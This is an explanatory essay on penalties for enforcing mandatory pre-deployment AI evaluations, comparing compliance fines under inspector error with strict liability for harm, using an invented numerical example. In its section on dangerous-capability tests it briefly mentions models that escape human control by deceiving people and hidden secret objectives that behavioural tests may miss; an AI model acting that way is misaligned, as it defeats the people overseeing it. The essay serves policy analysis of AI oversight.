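# Penalties for Enforcing Mandatory Pre-Deployment AI Evaluations When Inspection Is Imperfect

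## What would a mandatory evaluation require, and what can an inspector see?

Under a mandatory pre-deployment evaluation, a company that builds a highly capable AI model must by law test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The United States already vets medicines, cars and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that the most powerful AI models should be vetted too.

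A mandatory evaluation is hard to enforce because most of the evidence about how a company tested its model is on the company's own computers, and an inspector who sees it may still judge it wrongly. Lawmakers can either fine the company when an inspector finds that it broke the rule or make it pay when its model causes harm. Fines require inspectors who are right often enough. Making the company pay for harm works only if victims can trace the damage to its model and it has enough money to cover it.

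The *developer* is the company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and decides whether to release it.

### What the test involves

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can carry out, or seriously help with, severe harm such as a biological or cyber attack. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave early examples of what to look for, including a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and one that escapes human control by deceiving people. They proposed using the results to decide whether and how a developer deploys the model, with deployment under added safeguards as a middle option.

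Evaluators set the model tasks and score what it does. The score depends heavily on how hard they try to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call *elicitation*. A model may refuse a question that a version without trained-in refusals would answer, or fail once and succeed within five attempts. The score also depends on the evaluators' access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access only lets evaluators query the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives full access to the internals and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) to see what it could be made to do.

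### What the law would ask for

The European Union has set out such a duty in some detail. Developers can sign its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks (roughly, the large-scale ones) and analyse each of them, partly by running evaluations. It must then decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and repeat the process. It must also report its measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

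American proposals are similar. A Senate bill from September 2025, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would allow deployment only if the developer takes part in government testing. A draft Anthropic pitched to Congress a year later would have developers test their models, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

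Few such requirements are binding yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but only two, in the EU and South Korea, are binding on the company that built the model. Under the usual arrangement, the developer tests its own model.

A *mandated evaluation* is a dangerous-capability evaluation that the law requires before deployment. An *inspection* is a check by a regulator or its appointed auditor on whether the developer carried out the mandated evaluation properly and reported it truthfully.

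That check is easier or harder depending on how lawmakers word the duty. They can prescribe a test protocol or require only that the developer's testing be adequate. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, observe that specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, they would mostly start with broad principles, under close oversight, and make the rules more specific over time. That seems sensible while the science is young, but it leaves early inspectors with many judgement calls, which are a source of mistakes.

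### Why a developer might test too little

Testing takes money and, more importantly, time. Outside evaluations take up staff time at the developer, and Charnock and colleagues note that longer ones can interfere with release schedules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period, lists engineering, security, legal and management effort among the resources required.

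A developer loses more from delay when it has rivals. Schuett and colleagues argue that developers may sacrifice safety to win a race if they believe the winner takes most of the market. They also note that much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders, and that the damages could exceed what the developer can pay. A developer that spends another month on tests therefore bears the full cost of the delay but gets only part of the benefit.

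Several developers run evaluations and invite outsiders in without being legally required to, because the results help them make better decisions and reassure customers and governments. The worry is that developers will test less than the public would want, for example by skipping an extra two weeks of elicitation.

### Four ways to break the rule

Skipping the test is the crudest breach and the easiest to catch, if the law requires records. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a regime in which companies keep auditable logs of their capability evaluations and regulators get periodic access. If a model is on sale and its log is empty, the inspector has nearly all the evidence needed to show a breach.

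Testing that is too weak is harder to establish. The EU code calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight AI companies disclose about their testing with that standard. The relevant choices include how much computing the model may use while it answers, which tools it has, and whether evaluators fine-tuned it first. Good logs will record all of these, but competent inspectors could still disagree about whether the effort was enough. The best evidence is probably a rerun. If the inspector gives the same model better tools and it does far more damage in the test, the developer would need to explain why its own test found so much less.

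A developer can also run a sound test and misreport the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. An inspector needs the raw results to compare with the report, and some assurance that they are complete, because a developer could run a test many times and hand over only the runs it likes. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and in January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

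Finally, a developer can get an adverse result and deploy anyway. The release is public, so the breach is obvious if the regulator already has the result. But where the law allows deployment with safeguards, the inspector has to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. A developer that intends to deploy regardless also has a strong incentive to misreport the result first, which makes the breach hard to detect.

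What an inspector can see depends partly on legal powers, which are now broad in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* page on the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and access to the hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the inspection. Evaluators who work by invitation have had much less access. Charnock and colleagues found that they often got black-box access and had days rather than weeks to work; two outside organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

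An inspector with access to the model can learn what it is capable of, but needs records and interviews to find out what the developer did in the weeks before release and what its managers knew.

### Being wrong about the model and being wrong about the developer

Two kinds of mistake can occur. The first is *evaluation error*, in which the test misses a dangerous capability that the model has (a false negative) or overstates one (a false positive). *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour work well for bounded capabilities but are fragile when used to show that something hidden, such as a secret objective, is absent.

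*Inspection error* is a mistake about the developer's conduct. The inspector clears a developer that broke the rule, or condemns one that followed it.

A developer can do everything the law asks and still release a dangerous model because the best available test missed something, while another can skip the test on a model that turns out to be harmless. An inspector who infers misconduct from the model's danger will misjudge both developers. The test's errors and the inspector's errors also affect each other. If honest reruns of the same test give widely different scores, then a gap between the developer's score and the inspector's is poor evidence of weak testing. The size of each kind of error in practice needs to be measured separately.

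Two probabilities summarise inspection for enforcement purposes. The *detection rate*, q1, is the probability that a non-compliant developer receives a sanction. It combines the chance of an inspection with the chance that the inspector catches the breach. The *false-sanction rate*, q0, is the probability that a compliant developer receives a sanction.

Both come out of a standard model in the economics of law enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, start with a probability p that the authorities pick someone up, and add a probability εA that they wrongly let a guilty party go and a probability εC that they wrongly convict an innocent one. If inspectors are equally likely to examine guilty and innocent developers, then

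q1 = p(1 − εA) and q0 = pεC.

Different inspectorates can have the same q1 and q0. Suppose one examines every developer, misses half of the violators and wrongly finds one in twenty compliant developers in violation. Another examines only half of the developers, never misses a violator among them and wrongly finds one in ten of the compliant developers it examines in violation. In both cases q1 is 0.5 and q0 is 0.05, so a developer deciding whether to comply faces the same odds.

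Funding affects these numbers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, determines how binding a pre-release requirement is. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little for systematic assessment, and calls for at least $100 million a year.

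### What the penalty attaches to

A *compliance-based penalty* is imposed when an inspector finds that the developer broke the rule, whether or not harm follows. A *harm-based penalty* is imposed when harm is traced to the developer's system, whether or not the developer broke a rule. Economists usually call the first kind an act-based sanction. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a firm stores chemicals in a substandard tank, and the state can either fine it for the tank or wait and fine it for any spill. According to Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment*, act-based sanctions are very common in administrative law and regulation, while harm-based ones belong more to criminal law.

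Besides penalizing an act, the state can prevent it. In urgent cases, the European Commission may keep a model off the market while it investigates a suspected infringement. The state can use this power alongside either kind of penalty.

Control and feasibility are two useful criteria for comparing the penalties. *Control* is how closely a penalty can bring the developer's choices to those the regulator wants. *Feasibility* is whether the state can impose a penalty of the needed size and form, given the evidence, the developer's assets and the law. Shavell (2003) discusses the considerations behind both in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*. Control depends largely on who knows more about the danger. When the state knows little about how risky an act is, waiting for harm before imposing a penalty has an advantage, because the harm is evidence of the risk.

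Whether a penalty can deter someone often depends on their wealth. In Shavell's example, an act earns someone 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only when harm occurs deters that person only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone who has at least 50. A party with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is *judgment-proof*. Once a penalty exceeds that party's assets, raising it further adds no deterrence.

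A fine for breaking the rule has to satisfy two conditions. The *deterrence condition* is that the developer does at least as well by following the rule as by breaking it. The *participation condition* is that the developer does at least as well by following the rule as by not deploying in the jurisdiction at all, which is a concern when inspectors sometimes fine developers who followed the rule. The fines that meet both conditions form the *fine window*, which can be empty.

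### A running example

The figures below are invented. They make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates of any real developer, model or regulator.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Developer's gain from breaking the rule | $100 million |
| Developer's profit from lawful deployment | $1 billion |
| Detection rate, q1 | 0.5 |
| False-sanction rate, q0 | 0.05 |
| Size of the harm, if it happens | $50 billion |
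| Probability of harm without the evaluation | 1% |
| Probability of harm with the evaluation | 0.2% |
| Chance that someone traces the harm to the developer | 0.5 |
| Most the developer can pay | $5 billion |

The $100 million represents saved testing costs and the value of an earlier release. Harm is still possible after the evaluation, because tests miss things and safeguards fail.

On these numbers the rule is worth having, because the evaluation costs the developer $100 million and reduces expected harm by $400 million, from $500 million (1% of $50 billion) to $100 million. The example simplifies by treating breaking the rule as a single act with a single detection rate. An inspector should find a skipped test far more often than a doctored report.

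## When does a fine for breaking the rule work if inspectors make mistakes?

A developer that thinks it might escape detection will compare its gain from breaking the rule with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In the running example, the gain is $100 million and the detection rate is 0.5. If inspectors never fined anyone by mistake, a fine of $200 million would be just large enough to offset the gain. If they caught only one violator in twenty, the fine would have to be $2 billion.

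Both fines deter equally well, but the larger one needs far fewer inspectors. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker pointed out that catching offenders uses resources, while a fine only transfers money from the offender to everyone else. The state can therefore lower the probability of conviction, raise the fine in proportion, and keep the number of offences the same while spending less. In the simplest case, repeating this always saves money, so the best policy is a very low probability of conviction and a very large fine.

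Becker had reservations about this argument. It works if offenders are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about their average result. Offenders who like risk will offend more when punishment becomes rarer and harsher, and Becker thought the American crime statistics of the time suggested that offenders did like risk. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when punishments are very high, so a larger fine could deter less. Suppose a regulator doubles a fine from $200 million to $400 million, and tribunals' reluctance to impose it lowers the chance of a fine from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected fine falls from $100 million to $80 million, and breaking the rule becomes profitable again.

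Still, most real fines are far below Becker's extreme. Polinsky and Shavell note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) that American fines for corporate health and safety violations are often minuscule compared with the company's assets. In 1995 the US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns and ordinarily added a 20% penalty to the unpaid tax, so a taxpayer who withheld a dollar of tax could expect to pay about two cents.

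*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with much larger fines, under India's data-protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. If the company cheats, there is a 15% chance that a data breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, which would mean a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a further 1 billion in lost reputation. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Even a probability of about 2.9% would make the expected loss equal to that cost, so deterrence is more likely to fail because the regulator detects almost nothing. The figures are illustrative, and they omit the possibility that a company complies and is fined anyway.

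### Adding mistaken fines

Write F for everything a developer loses when it receives a sanction, including lost customers as well as the fine itself, and G for its gain from breaking the rule. To keep things short, the calculations below call F "the fine". A developer that follows the rule expects to earn

profit − q0F,

because inspectors sometimes fine it by mistake. A developer that breaks the rule expects to earn

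profit + G − q1F.

Following the rule is at least as good as breaking it when

(q1 − q0)F ≥ G.

This is the deterrence condition, and it requires a fine of at least G/(q1 − q0). In the running example, the minimum fine is $100 million divided by 0.45, or about $222 million, compared with $200 million when inspectors make no false accusations. False accusations raise the minimum because a developer that might be fined even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

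Polinsky and Shavell show that q1 − q0, the gap between a violator's and a compliant developer's chance of being fined, equals p(1 − εA − εC), where p is the probability of inspection and εA and εC are the inspector's two error rates. An extra percentage point of either error therefore weakens deterrence by the same amount. If q1 and q0 are equal, no fine deters violations, however large it is.

Mistaken fines also limit how high the fine can go. A compliant developer will stay in the market only if

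q0F ≤ profit.

This is the participation condition. In the running example the ceiling is $1 billion divided by 0.05, or $20 billion, though the developer can pay at most $5 billion. The fine window runs from the floor to the ceiling, and here it is very wide. The table below varies the inputs.

| Change to the running example | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine a compliant developer accepts |
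|---|---|---|
| None | $222 million | $20 billion |
| Detection rate halves to 0.25 | $500 million | $20 billion |
| False-sanction rate doubles to 0.1 | $250 million | $10 billion |
| Gain from breaking the rule doubles | $444 million | $20 billion |
| Lawful profit halves | $222 million | $10 billion |
| Half as many inspections (q1 = 0.25, q0 = 0.025) | $444 million | $40 billion |
| Less accurate enforcement (q1 = 0.2, q0 = 0.1) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
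| Less accurate enforcement and a profit of $80 million | $1 billion | $800 million |

Raising the fine deters cheating but makes lawful deployment less attractive. Better detection lowers the minimum fine needed to deter cheating without changing the maximum fine at which lawful deployment is still worthwhile. Reducing mistaken fines lowers the minimum and raises the maximum. In this example, though, a regulator concerned about the minimum should improve detection first, because detection has much more room for improvement.

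In the last row, no fine works, because any fine large enough to deter this developer from breaking the rule is also too large for it to accept taking part, even if it complies.

### When is there any fine that works?

For a window to exist, the floor must not exceed the ceiling, so G/(q1 − q0) must be at most profit/q0. Rearranging gives

profit/G ≥ 1/(q1/q0 − 1).

At exact equality, only one size of fine works. The right-hand side depends on the ratio q1/q0, which is how many times likelier a violator is to be fined than a compliant developer. In the running example the ratio is 10, and a developer needs a lawful profit of at least one ninth of its gain from cheating, or about $11 million. If the ratio were 2, the profit would have to be at least as large as the gain, $100 million, and if it were 1.2, at least five times the gain.

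If inspectors are equally likely to visit compliant and non-compliant developers, the frequency of inspection does not affect this ratio, because q1/q0 equals (1 − εA)/εC. Hiring more inspectors of the same quality lowers the fine that the regulator needs, but if the window is empty, it will not make any fine work. More accurate inspectors can make a fine workable, as can visiting developers with suspicious records more often than the rest.

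This also means that mistaken fines alone do not refute Becker's argument. If the regulator halves inspections and doubles the fine from $222 million to $444 million, a compliant developer still expects to pay about $11 million in mistaken fines. A risk-neutral developer would be indifferent to the change, but a risk-averse one would be worse off. Polinsky and Shavell argue that this can justify a much lower fine, since the people who obey a law usually far outnumber those who break it.

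When the window is empty, no fine gets the developer to deploy and comply. Suppose the developer with a lawful profit of $80 million faces a detection rate of 0.2 and a false-sanction rate of 0.1. If the fine is $700 million, it expects to make $10 million by complying and $40 million by cheating, so it cheats. If the fine is $850 million, it expects to lose $5 million by complying and make $10 million by cheating, so a scrupulous company would leave the market and an unscrupulous one would stay. Above $900 million, both would leave.

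The relevant profit is what the developer earns in the jurisdiction that imposes the fine, after paying for the mandated evaluation, so a small country has a lower ceiling than a large one. If the developer in the running example earned only $20 million in a country with the less accurate enforcement from the table, it would accept a fine of up to $200 million, but deterring it would take a fine of $1 billion.

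Polinsky and Shavell describe a remedy from the economist Ivan Png, which is to set the fine high enough to deter violations and subsidize everyone who takes part in the activity. For the developer with an $80 million profit, a $1 billion fine means expected mistaken fines of $100 million, so it would need a $20 million subsidy to break even. Violators would also receive the subsidy, so it would not affect the choice between complying and cheating. Paying AI companies to deploy would be hard to defend politically. An appeal process that cancels mistaken fines seems more promising, as long as it does not also let off too many violators.

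A regulator can also take away the profit instead of adding a fine. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) study a client who pays a company for a service and sometimes sends an inspector to check whether the company followed safety procedures. The inspector is always right, and a company that fails the check loses its payment. When safety procedures become more expensive, the client should pay more but may be able to inspect less, because the company has more to lose.

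Withdrawing permission to deploy works similarly. Suppose the developer in the running example loses all its profit from the model if sanctioned, but pays no fine. It expects $950 million from complying (95% of $1 billion) and $550 million from cheating (50% of $1.1 billion), so it complies. A compliant developer also never expects to lose money by entering. But the threat is weak against a company with little lawful profit to lose. If that profit is $80 million and enforcement is less accurate, the company expects $72 million from complying and $144 million from cheating, so it cheats.

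Fallah and Jordan also find that a client with a limited inspection budget may stop checking many of the companies that are expensive to inspect, even if they are otherwise identical to the rest. Companies then gain by making themselves hard to inspect. An AI developer with disorganised logs and slow access procedures could reduce its chance of being caught this way, so it would make sense to penalise obstruction separately.

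### How much evidence should an inspector need?

When an inspector reruns a test and finds more danger than the developer reported, the inspector has to decide how large the difference must be to count as proof of inadequate testing. Requiring a smaller difference catches more violators but also more developers that tested properly, so changing the regulator's evidence threshold moves q1 and q0 in the same direction.

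The figures in this table are invented, like those in the running example. The last column is the average amount a compliant developer would lose to mistaken fines if the regulator set the smallest fine that deters violations.

| Evidence required | q1 | q0 | q1 − q0 | Smallest fine that deters | Expected loss when compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 | $345 million | $3 million |
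| Strong | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | $222 million | $11 million |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | $200 million | $40 million |
| Weak | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | $250 million | $113 million |

If deterrence were all that mattered, the regulator would pick the threshold with the largest gap between q1 and q0, which here is the moderate-evidence threshold. Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, derives the general rule that the regulator should keep relaxing the threshold until one more percentage point of correct sanctions brings one more percentage point of mistaken ones.

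Kaplow then shows that the rule is a poor guide when mistaken sanctions can scare people away from useful activities. In that case, the best threshold depends on how harmful violations are, how valuable and common the lawful activity is, and how many people are close to changing their minds about doing either. Almost none of this matters in the deterrence-only version, because both kinds of mistake affect the same decision, whether to commit a violation. Once lawful activity can be discouraged too, false accusations affect a different decision, whether to take part at all.

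Moving from strong to moderate evidence in the table lowers the necessary fine by a tenth and nearly quadruples a compliant developer's expected loss. That seems a poor choice if the regulator is free to set the fine. But if the law caps fines at $210 million, only moderate evidence would deter, because every other threshold needs a larger fine. Lawmakers who set a low cap to protect companies could therefore expose the careful ones to more false accusations. Kaplow makes the related point that concern for the innocent can be a reason for maximal sanctions, because they let the authorities demand stronger proof.

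In *Deterrence versus judicial error*, Demougin and Fluet (2005) argue that the common-law standard of proof may well give people the strongest incentive to behave properly, although it does not minimise mistakes as lawyers usually suppose it does. They interpret the higher standard in civil-law countries as a compromise between incentives and avoiding mistakes. In separate work on negligence, they find that a "preponderance of evidence" standard gives the strongest incentive to take care even when the parties have unequal access to evidence and distort it. This is encouraging for AI inspection, where the developer holds most of the evidence.

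Kaplow objects that courts understand preponderance differently. They ask whether a particular defendant more likely than not broke the rule, and the answer depends on how many people break it. Suppose 5 of every 100 developers break the rule. If the regulator required moderate evidence, it would on average fine 3.5 violators and 19 compliant developers. If it required very strong evidence, it would fine 1.5 violators and about one compliant developer. A court reviewing the fines issued under the moderate threshold would have good reason to think most of them were mistaken.

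As more developers comply, a larger share of fines will be mistakes, and if every developer complied, every fine would be. A regulator that wants courts to uphold its fines will probably need fairly strong evidence. That requirement lets more violators escape fines, so the regulator will have to make up the lost deterrence with larger fines or more inspections.

### A model of audits and false accusations

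The same trade-offs appear in research on *strategic classification*, the study of how people respond when an algorithm scores them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, consider a lender who scores applicants on their income, a credential and the assets they report. An applicant who falls short can improve honestly or fake something. The lender chooses how likely it is to detect a fake on each item and how severely to penalise fakes.

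In the model, applicants know the audit policy in advance and the lender sticks to it, which real inspectors may not do. The chance of detection depends on which item an applicant fakes, not on the size of the lie. The penalty is capped. In the main version, the costs of faking and improving rise in proportion to how much the applicant fakes or improves.

Under these assumptions, faking an item stops paying when

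p × Δ ≥ D.

Here p is the probability of detection, Δ is how much more the applicant values being accepted than getting caught, and D is what the applicant saves by faking instead of improving honestly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call this boundary the deterrence frontier. If honest improvement costs more than acceptance is worth, D is instead the whole profit from faking, and an effective audit leads the applicant not to apply rather than to improve.

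In the paper's numerical example, an applicant can earn the credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake the asset report at a cost of 0.2, and being caught faking costs a further Δ = 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3 (0.2 plus 5% of 2), so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same when the chance of detection is 20%.

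The lender has to check the other items too. Faking income costs the applicant 0.3, or 0.4 if there is a 5% chance of detection, so auditing only the asset report would lead the applicant to fake income instead. Similarly, a regulator that checks only whether a developer ran a test gives the developer a reason to run a weak test.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti then add false accusations to a simplified version of their model, with one item that applicants can fake. An audit that catches a faker with probability p also flags an honest applicant with probability αp, where α is less than 1. The lender's accuracy is highest at the audit level where faking stops being worthwhile, as long as auditing at that level is better than not auditing at all. Beyond that level no one is faking, so extra audits only flag honest applicants, who stop applying if auditing increases further. Social welfare follows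 the same pattern under a similar condition.

Those two turning points correspond to the floor and ceiling of the fine window, except that in this version the floor is always below the ceiling. Fakers and honest applicants are separate groups, and a would-be faker who stays away can't be falsely accused. An AI developer, however, can be fined by mistake even if it follows the rule. This weakens its reason to comply, which is why its window can be empty.

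The model also bears on Becker's argument because applicants respond only to the product of detection and penalty. The lender can therefore deter them equally well with frequent audits and mild penalties or with rare audits and harsh ones. A lender who does not bear the harm of false accusations will choose the harshest penalty available and audit as little as possible. A planner who counts that harm will audit more and penalise less, and welfare peaks at an intermediate penalty if the legal maximum is high enough to allow one. In the worked case, when faking becomes more tempting, the planner should increase detection and leave the penalty unchanged.

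This argument depends on the assumption that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty. If the harm were proportional to the penalty, halving the audits and doubling the penalty would leave the expected harm unchanged, and the planner would agree with Becker. For a large AI developer, a mistaken $20 million fine is a nuisance, and two of them do roughly twice the harm. A mistaken $5 billion fine could put the company in the running example out of business. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for fines that threaten a developer's survival but doubtful for ordinary ones, so regulators can probably raise small fines before this objection applies.

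Even the best policy may leave some violations, so occasional breaches don't necessarily mean the regulator is doing a bad job. If all applicants face the same audit rate, raising it first deters those who would lose the most if caught. Deterring everyone is worthwhile only if audits cost almost nothing.

### Side effects of large fines

Large fines are most likely to drive out careful companies with thin profits, and a demanding rule makes this worse. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. In the model, minimum safety requirements increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might make the supplier leave the market. The analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes.

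Higher testing costs narrow the range of workable fines by raising the floor and lowering the ceiling. If the mandated evaluation in the running example cost another $50 million, the developer's lawful profit would fall to $950 million and its gain from cheating would rise to $150 million. The floor would rise from $222 million to $333 million, and the ceiling would fall from $20 billion to $19 billion. This hardly matters for this developer, but the same added cost could leave no workable fine for a smaller one.

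Companies can also stay in the market and avoid whatever attracts inspectors. Kaplow mentions that doctors may turn away high-risk patients because they fear mistaken malpractice claims. An AI developer might drop a useful biology model for the same reason, even if the model would have passed a fair test.

Developers that stay may do more than the law requires, just to protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell explain this with an inspector who observes a company's precautions imperfectly. Suppose the law requires ten weeks of testing, and the inspector's estimate is equally likely to be off by any amount up to two weeks in either direction. A developer that tests for exactly ten weeks has a 50% chance of appearing to fall short. Testing for eleven weeks reduces that chance to 25%, and testing for twelve eliminates it. If every developer is inspected and the fine is $222 million, each extra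 week saves about $55 million in expected fines. A developer that can test for $20 million a week will therefore test for twelve weeks.

Two more weeks of real testing might be worthwhile for a dangerous model, but the developer is paying to look compliant. If extensive documentation impresses the inspector as much as a better test does, and costs less, the developer will produce the documentation. Larger fines strengthen this incentive as well as the incentive to test.

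Very large fines can also remove the reason to avoid worse breaches. Suppose the fine for a weak test is already $5 billion, the most the developer in the running example can pay. Once it has run a weak test, it risks no larger fine by doctoring the results, and doing so may even keep the inspector from noticing the weak test. Economists call discouraging the worse offence with a higher penalty *marginal deterrence*. It requires smaller fines for smaller breaches, but Polinsky and Shavell warn that those fines may be too low to prevent them.

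The conflict is milder when one inspection can uncover several kinds of breach, as an inspection of a developer's testing records can. The regulator has to inspect often enough to deter the worst breach with the largest fine available. Polinsky and Shavell show that, at that rate of inspection, lower fines are enough to deter the rest. For example, if the gap between q1 and q0 were only 0.05 for doctored reports, a $5 billion fine would still offset a gain of up to $250 million. If the same inspections produced a gap of 0.45 for weak tests, a $222 million fine would offset a $100 million gain, and a developer that had run a weak test would still risk a much larger fine by lying about it.

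## When does a penalty for harm make a developer test its model first?

Under a harm-based penalty, a developer that skips a test pays only if its model later does damage and someone traces the damage back to the developer. The threat of a large penalty can still lead the developer to test, because testing makes that penalty less likely.

The simplest penalty for harm is *strict liability*, under which the developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Weil (2024) defends this rule in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that the standard remedy is to make them pay. Much of accident law instead uses *negligence*, under which victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil's summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in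 Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that under current American law declining to build or deploy the system doesn't count as one.

In a negligence case, the court must decide whether the developer's testing was good enough, much as an inspector would. Under strict liability, the court only needs to establish how much damage there was and whose model caused it, so nobody has to inspect anything before release. The developer chooses its own precautions, and it usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. If two more weeks of elicitation would reduce its expected damages by more than they cost, it has a reason to do the extra work even if no rule mentions elicitation. Weil adds that negligence only pushes companies to adopt well-established precautions, while a strictly liable developer also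 gains from inventing better ones.

### The condition for testing

Write h0 for the probability of harm if the developer skips the evaluation and h1 for the probability if it runs it. Let t be the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer, and H the penalty it then pays. A developer that tests expects to earn

profit − h1tH,

and a developer that skips the test expects to earn

profit + G − h0tH,

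where G is again the gain from breaking the rule. Testing is at least as good when

(h0 − h1) × t × H ≥ G.

A harm-based penalty makes a developer test its model first when the expected penalty avoided by testing is at least as large as the gain from not testing. The expected penalty avoided is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the harm is traced to the developer and by how much testing reduces the probability of harm.

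In the running example, the evaluation lowers the probability of harm from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of tracing the harm is 0.5. Each dollar of penalty therefore adds 0.4 cents of deterrence, so offsetting the $100 million gain from skipping the evaluation takes a penalty of $25 billion. That is half of the $50 billion harm, so a developer that actually had to pay for all the damage would run the test.

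But this developer can pay only $5 billion. Its expected penalty is 0.4% of $5 billion, or $20 million, whether a court orders it to pay $25 billion or $1 trillion, so the developer skips the test.

| Change to the running example | Penalty that would make it test | Expected deterrent if it can pay $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 billion | $20 million |
| Someone always traces the harm | $12.5 billion | $40 million |
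| Chance of tracing falls to 0.1 | $125 billion | $4 million |
| The test removes all risk of harm | $20 billion | $25 million |
| Harm is five times as likely, with or without the test | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Gain from skipping the test falls to $20 million | $5 billion | $20 million |

The developer would test only in the last two rows. Even with a perfect test and perfect tracing, the deterrent would be just $50 million. Liability leads a developer of this size to test when the test is cheap or the harm is fairly likely, but the harms that dangerous-capability evaluations target are mostly rare and enormous.

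The penalty is unlikely to drive careful developers out of the market. Even with a $25 billion penalty, a developer that runs the evaluation expects to pay $25 million of its $1 billion profit for harm that the evaluation fails to prevent. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason not to release a model whose remaining risk costs more than the model earns.

### Why the threat may be weaker than it looks

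Because the developer in the example is judgment-proof, an accident that does $5 billion of damage costs it the same as one that does $50 billion. It therefore also has little reason to spend money on making a bad accident less severe. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in cases where nobody could enforce an award, because the damage would bankrupt the company, exceed any plausible insurance policy and, in the worst cases, leave no court to hear the claim.

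Delay weakens the threat further. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) opens with a 2019 case in which a California court ordered the paint maker Sherwin-Williams to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for damage from lead paint in the decades before the United States banned it in 1978. In that case, the company was still around to pay. Suppose the developer in the running example discounts the future at 10% a year and would pay ten years after release. A $5 billion payment is then equivalent to paying about $1.9 billion today, and the deterrent falls from $20 million to less than $8 million.

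It can also be hard to prove whose model caused a harm. Weil is fairly optimistic about this, at least compared with climate change, where nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. If terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of a model that Meta had released openly, Meta could plausibly be liable. If the same release instead helped Chinese labs catch up, and that pressured OpenAI into rushing out a system that hurt people, no court would hold Meta responsible. Developers can also shift liability by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill on strict liability for catastrophic AI harm, partly because, it says, frontier developers routinely use business contracts to pass liability to customers who have limited ability to test the model.

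Finally, the developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an AI system to a limited group of users, learn something about its harms, and then release it widely or withdraw it. If the developer must pay for all the harm that occurs and shares society's beliefs about how likely harm is, its choices about testing and release are best for society. If it is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and will release systems that the public would want it to hold back. If it is certain that its system is harmless, the prospect of paying for harm has no effect on its choices.

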